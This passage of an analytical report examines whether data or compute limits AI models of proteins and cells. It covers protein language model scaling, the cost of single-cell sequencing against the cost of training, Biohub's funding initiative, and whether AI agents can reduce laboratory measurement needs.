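ESMFold2 is built on a protein language model, a network that learns from sequences alone by predicting hidden or upcoming amino acids. These models allow a direct test of scale because sequence data is plentiful and, as the noise experiments showed, robust to errors. According to Epoch AI, the largest use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold.

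Researchers often test them on the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements of thousands of altered proteins. Without further training, the usual score for a mutation is

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each at that position. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, list three families in which the largest models do worse.

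| Model family | Sizes that did better | Sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion parameters | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 and 3 billion | 10 and 46 billion |

The formula helps explain this. A model that gives all 20 amino acids a probability of 5% scores every mutation as 0, or harmless. A model that gives the original amino acid a probability of 99.9% scores every mutation as very harmful, so neither model can rank mutations. Larger models are better at predicting natural sequences, so they move towards the second extreme. For PTEN, a protein that protects against cancer, scores from the 150-million-parameter ESM2 had a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, while the correlations for the smallest and largest versions were below 0.3.

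The scoring method is therefore partly responsible for the decline. Larger models do benefit when they have some laboratory measurements to learn from. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that larger ProGen3 models gained more from such training and could generate viable proteins from a much wider range of families.

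Design also affects how much compute helps. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that ESM2 models with 650 million or more parameters reach most of their performance on mutations by the middle layers, and later layers add little. In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss of an amino-acid model by only about 4.5%, based on the fitted exponent of 0.020. When the researchers translated the same sequences into a vocabulary learned by another network, the exponent was 0.038, which means the loss fell by about 8% per tenfold increase. The two losses are not on the same scale, but the larger exponent was achieved without new sequences.

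The evidence on whether adding training sequences improves protein language models is mixed. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 versions of the AMPLIFY model, each trained on a different year's copy of a public database from 2011 to 2024. Performance at predicting the effects of mutations rose and fell from year to year, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 although the database gained a billion sequences. The best version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with laboratory results. A simple model trained on that version's embeddings and a tenth of the laboratory measurements for each protein reached 0.52.

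Some of that gain arose because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and test sets, which made the test easier. Labels still helped when Spinner and colleagues tested only on positions absent from the training set, whereas the year of the sequence data made no consistent difference. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, a single laboratory dataset improved predictions about as much as a decade of new sequences. This comparison also overstates the benefit of labels, because the later datasets used for testing covered nearly the same mutations.

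Cleaner data may help more than extra data. In a review of the field, arogozhnikov (2026) notes that AMPLIFY's largest gains in predicting sequences coincided with the largest clean-ups of the database. arogozhnikov also finds that models combining alignments with structures beat much larger ones trained only on sequences, which somewhat supports using several kinds of data.

More varied sequences have helped with other tasks. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* found diminishing returns and overfitting when models repeatedly processed the standard database, and added metagenomic sequences to avoid this. The *Model Card for Dayhoff*, a Microsoft project, reports that metagenomic and synthetic sequences increased the share of generated proteins that cells could produce.

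The strongest case for scale is ESMC, the language model behind ESMFold2. Biohub (2026) trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences from across the tree of life. The largest version has 6 billion parameters and, according to *ESMC 6B*, took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, over 30 times as many as one AlphaFold 2 training run. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* shows that its predictions of which amino acids touch were still improving at that size. When Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind to five medical targets, 36% to 88% of the designs worked in the laboratory. Compute clearly helped here, but the system still depended on the PDB because it also learned from PDB structures and AlphaFold 2's predictions.

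### Why cells are a harder case

Two laboratories that crystallise the same protein usually find nearly the same shape, even with different equipment. Chemical bonds also have known lengths and atoms cannot overlap, so software can catch many mistakes from the PDB entry alone. An RNA profile has no comparable check. High activity in stress genes may come from illness or from slow preservation of the sample, and physics rules out neither. This is partly why the PDB could include structures made with thousands of protocols, and collections of cell data may need more uniformity than it did.

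The inputs also differ. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and evolution has produced billions of related sequences that reveal which positions touch. A cell's RNA at one moment determines much less about what the cell will do next, which also depends on its proteins, its neighbours, the donor and the time since the last disturbance. Public atlases of unperturbed cells are also huge, but the benchmarks showed that they help only slightly in predicting the effects of perturbations. Fold-switching proteins are a closer comparison because their correct structure changes with conditions, and AlphaFold 2 seems to predict them by relying on structures in its training data.

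## What data and compute cost, and where the money goes

If the bottleneck is the input that improves a model most per dollar, identifying it requires both prices and scaling curves. For cell models of today's size, measuring the cells costs far more than training a model on them.

### What a measurement costs

Sequencing the RNA of a million cells costs about $36,500, or 3.65 cents per cell, according to *Cost of single cell RNA sequencing* (2025), a price guide on a personal website. Small experiments cost more per cell; the guide gives $2,700 for 20,000 cells, or 13.5 cents each.

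Barcoding, which tags each RNA molecule with the cell it came from, accounts for about $10,000 of the price for a million cells. This fits with 10x Genomics' *GEM-X Flex Gene Expression*, which advertises kits at less than 1 cent per cell. Most of the rest pays for sequencing. *Sequencing Costs*, from the same website as the price guide, lists just under €33,000 for sequencing a million cells at 50,000 reads each. A laboratory can save money by taking fewer reads, but it will detect fewer molecules per cell and get noisier data.

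Samples from many donors can cost much more than the cells. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Service Fees* lists $2,700 per sample for outside academics who bring more than five samples. A project that wanted 100 million cells from 10,000 donors would pay $3.65 million at 3.65 cents per cell, but $27 million at $2,700 per donor. The university also runs up to four samples together for $3,750, which would bring the total down to $9.4 million. A project this large would negotiate better prices, but variety would still be the expensive part, and the scaling experiments suggested that it helps more than extra cells of the same kind.

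Pairing measurements can be cheap by comparison. The university charges the same customers $3,050 per sample to measure RNA and open chromatin in the same cells, 13% more than for RNA alone. Measuring the two separately would cost $5,050. Any extra sequencing could widen the price gap between paired data and RNA alone.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, gave the University of North Carolina (UNC) $40 million for cancer vaccine research (ABC7, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). Mahajan and Trefethen of the Foundation write in *Public Data for Health* (2026) that the project will cover "hundreds of tumors". That would be $100,000 per tumour for 400 tumours, or about $44,000 for 900. These figures are upper limits on the cost of the measurements, since the grant may also pay for other work. The project measures the vaccine targets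 on a tumour's surface and how strongly the patient's immune system reacts to them. These measurements are unusual, so an H&E image paired with an RNA map should cost much less.

Laboratories usually pay for spatial transcriptomics by the slide. If a slide cost $5,000 (an invented figure), one large section would cost the full amount, but 50 small cores on the same slide would cost $100 each. Noetik's shared slides therefore save money and reduce confounding, although a small core shows less of each tumour.

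### Measuring 100 million perturbed cells and training on them

Parse Biosciences' *Scaling Single Cell Discovery to 100 Million Cells* describes a real experiment of this size. Researchers pooled 50 cancer cell lines, treated them with drugs at various doses, and measured 56,829 combinations of drug, dose and cell line, averaging about 1,760 cells each. At 3.65 cents per cell, that comes to $3.65 million, or $64 per combination, excluding the cost of growing and treating the cells.

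UCSF's *Tahoe Therapeutics Raises $30M to Build World’s Largest Dataset* (2025) reports that the company raised $30 million to measure a billion cells. That is roughly 3 cents per cell, if the money covers the whole dataset and nothing else.

Preparing this many cells for sequencing would now take about three weeks. 10x Genomics (2025) advertises a method that can prepare 100 million cells and 384 samples per week, and the experiment would involve about 1,137 samples with the 50 lines pooled. Sequencing the cells is a bigger job. At 50,000 reads per cell, a million cells fill two flow cells (the glass slides on which a sequencer reads DNA), according to *Sequencing Costs*, so 100 million cells would fill 200.

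The training costs below rest on four assumptions:

- The model reads 2,000 genes per cell, so one pass through the data covers 2 × 10¹¹ items.
- Training takes 6 × N × D operations, as in the scaling laws, with D counted in items.
- A graphics processor (GPU) carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100.
- Renting the GPU costs $3 per hour.

| Model size | Passes through the data | Operations | GPU hours | Cost |
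|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 1 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 | $250 |
| 1 billion parameters | 10 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 | $25,000 |
| 10 billion parameters | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 83,000 | $250,000 |

Measuring the cells costs about 150 times as much as training the 1-billion-parameter model once. Developers also make many trial runs, and about 15 full runs of the largest model would cost as much as the data. Salaries would add to both costs. On the same assumptions, training the largest ESMC protein model took about 165,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $500,000.

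Making the data more uniform would also cost more than a typical training run. Three reference samples in every batch of 96 would add about $117,000. If making the data reproducible added 20% to the cost, as Niepel and colleagues estimated for drug tests, that would be another $730,000.

Data are expensive outside biology too. Kandpal (2025) examined 64 language models and estimated that their training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. But their developers could collect existing text, whereas somebody has to pay for data on each new cell.

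If the bottleneck is the input that gives the most gain per dollar, the high price of data counts against data being the bottleneck. Sharipov and colleagues trained a model of 83.9 million parameters on 362 million cells. By their scaling formula, adding 1% more cells would lower the loss five times as much as adding 1% more parameters. But the extra cells would cost $132,000 if they were new, while the extra parameters would add less than $10 to the cost of the training run.

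Extra parameters are therefore the better buy at first, but even an unlimited number would lower this model's loss by only 0.008. Ten times as many cells would lower it by 0.04, at a cost of about $119 million, though more passes through existing cells might also provide some of that improvement. A developer with a limited budget should use up the cheap gains from compute first. After that, new data may be the only way to improve the model much.

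### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Biohub launched the largest programme of this kind in April 2026 with $500 million over five years. In October it announced that the total had reached $1.8 billion. The table shows how Biohub calculates this total.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for work inside Biohub, mainly on measurement technology; $100 million for outside research |
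| US Department of Energy | Over $500 million | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing over five years |
| US National Institutes of Health | Over $500 million | Datasets and repositories built with earlier federal funding |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | New technologies and multi-modal datasets |

Excluding the earlier federal spending, the total is about $1.3 billion, about $800 million of it new in October. Only part of the total will pay for measurements. The Department of Energy's share includes time on some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Biohub gives no split between data and compute. Biohub announced in April that its own $400 million will also pay for some data generation.

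Biohub also plans to increase its computing capacity tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028 (Biohub, 2025). At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, running them all for a year would cost about $263 million, while Biohub's pledge to the initiative averages $100 million per year. Owning GPUs can be cheaper than renting them, and Biohub also uses its GPUs for other work, such as protein models. Even so, its budget is not evidence that compute is plentiful.

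Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five. He thinks these models will need billions of cells and eventually trillions, according to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. At 3.65 cents each, a trillion cells would cost $36.5 billion, about 20 times the value of the whole initiative, so the price per cell would have to fall a long way.

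The figure of a trillion does not come from a measured scaling law. In Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026), Rives said of cells, "We don't yet know what the slope of the scaling law is." The slope determines how much a model would gain from each additional billion cells.

Commercial funders will get a year of exclusive access to the data before it becomes public (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push*). Government-funded data will have no such delay, according to KSL.

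### What Biohub plans to measure

Aevermann and colleagues set out a plan for cell data in 2025, before the initiative began.

| Dataset | Planned cells |
|---|---|
| 25 animal species | 100 million |
| 10,000 human donors and 100 mice, with each one's genome | 100 million |
| Cells with genes altered by CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | 250 million |
| Cells treated with drugs | 70 million |

Sequencing all 520 million cells would cost about $19 million at the price used above, or 4% of Biohub's $500 million, so most of the money must be for other things, such as collecting samples and developing instruments. The plan also includes imaging molecules inside cells, mapping where proteins are, and examining living tissue under microscopes.

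The cell datasets are mostly RNA measurements, with open-chromatin data for some of the species. Aevermann and colleagues argue that models need several modalities, but they call the benefit of combining them a hypothesis, based on the success of models that combine images with text. They plan to use the results of early models to choose which modalities to measure next.

The experiments share, by design, "anchor variables" such as tissue type, which connect the datasets. Most tissues contain several cell types, so a common tissue could provide the link between batches that the proof by Song, Chan and Wei requires.

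The standard file formats are mzML for mass spectrometry, OME-Zarr for images, and AnnData or TileDB-SOMA for sequencing. OME-Zarr and TileDB-SOMA divide large datasets into tiles, so a training program can load only the part it needs. Shared metadata would let a researcher search for healthy liver data from all mammals and keep only studies with both sequencing and mass spectrometry. The two measurements in such a study may still come from different livers, so the data may not be paired.

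Biohub will release datasets first and convert them to these formats over the following quarters. The data will stay at the institutions that produced them, because copying is expensive. Cloud companies charge about $50,000 or more to download a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and Carr estimates that moving or reformatting one dataset might cost $100,000. If 12 institutions each held a petabyte and downloaded everyone else's, they would pay $6.6 million, more than it would cost to sequence the 100 million cells in the example.

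### What the spending shows

AI companies and their foundations are also paying for biology data. The OpenAI Foundation has committed more than $125 million in grants to public health datasets. Besides the UNC project, Mahajan and Trefethen describe one project to measure how the body absorbs and distributes drugs and another to publish regulatory files from failed drugs. The Foundation's priorities include "connected" data, which follow biology across several steps and resemble what others call paired data.

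Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). The company wants to find treatments for rare diseases, so the laboratory may exist mainly to test drugs rather than to produce training data. The life-science company Danaher plans to open an automated antibody laboratory in early 2027, according to Zhang's *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), a Chinese report on AI companies moving into laboratory work.

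Some of these organisations have more compute than almost anyone, so their spending on measurements is good evidence that they think data are scarce. But their views are not all independent, because Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and co-founded Biohub, and Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs both belong to Alphabet.

Funders may also have reasons to pay for data that are unrelated to a technical bottleneck. Mahajan and Trefethen point out that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. Companies already buy their own compute, so a foundation could sensibly fund data even if data and compute would improve models equally. Zhang notes that a larger dataset does not guarantee better predictions.

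### Instruments that can follow a living cell

Plesa argues that spending money on more of the same data won't solve the underlying problem. A white blood cell chasing bacteria, for example, constantly senses its surroundings and corrects its course. Researchers can watch three or four glowing proteins in the living cell, or break it open and count RNA from thousands of genes. Breaking the cell open kills it, so tracking RNA over time requires a new batch of cells at each time point, which means comparing different cells.

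The argument for pairing also applies to time. Suppose a gene is active in half the cells at noon and in half an hour later. The gene may have stayed active in the same cells, or every cell may have switched. Snapshots of different cells would look identical in both cases, even with a trillion cells, so no amount of compute could distinguish them. That would require an instrument that measures the same cell twice.

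Plesa's example of a better instrument is the voltage clamp, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to work out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. The clamp continuously measures the voltage across a cell's membrane and supplies the current needed to hold that voltage at a chosen level. The amount of current shows how many channels in the membrane are open. The equations Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 still predict nerve impulses, but they cover only one controlled variable out of the thousands that describe a cell.

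Plesa's objection is strongest for predicting what a particular cell will do next, or for steering it. It matters less for classifying a tumour or predicting a drug's average effect after a day. Snapshots can still improve these predictions, as Illumina's win in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge suggests. Biohub's $400 million also partly addresses the objection, since it includes microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. However, researchers can label only a limited number of molecules at once.

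### Can compute replace new measurements?

Other critics think AI can get more out of the data biologists already have. UCSF's *Vevo Therapeutics Open Sources Tahoe-100M, the World's Largest Single-Cell Dataset* (2025) describes Arc Institute's collection of reprocessed public data, now called scBaseCount, as AI-curated. Sequencing scBaseCount's 502 million cells again would cost about $18 million. But reprocessing old data cannot add a drug or cell line that nobody tested.

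CellGemma's results and FlowState's second place in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge show that researchers can do a lot with existing data, although FlowState finished well behind Illumina, which had a new atlas. Neither result isolates the contribution of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

Agents can also design models cheaply. *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) describes CellForge, a team of agents that plans, codes and trains a model. A complex task uses up to 480,000 tokens (pieces of text), which would cost about $10 at an assumed price of $20 per million. A run typically takes four to eight hours, mostly to train the model. Better designs can sometimes make up for having less data. GF_CAB, for example, matched a model trained on 30 times as many cells. But the agents still need measured responses to test which designs work.

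Synthetic data are cheaper still. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) reports that generating and filtering 50,000 examples took about 99 GPU hours. At $3 per GPU hour, that is 0.6 cents per example, compared with $64 for each combination in the drug experiment. But the examples come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they can only repeat or recombine what that model has already learned. They may help a smaller model use existing knowledge, but they cannot show that a drug has an effect nobody would have predicted.

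The most promising use of compute may be to choose which experiments to run. The Scientist's *Smart Biology on a Budget* argues that predictive models make laboratory work faster and better targeted but do not replace it. If an agent could choose half of the 56,829 combinations and train a model on them that was as good as one trained on the full set, it would save about $1.8 million. To test this, researchers could have an agent choose one set of experiments and choose another at random, with the same laboratory budget for each, then train identical models on the two datasets and compare them on new cell lines. If the agent's choices produced the better model, compute would have increased the value of each dollar spent on measurement, which could be a reason to spend more on both compute and measurement.
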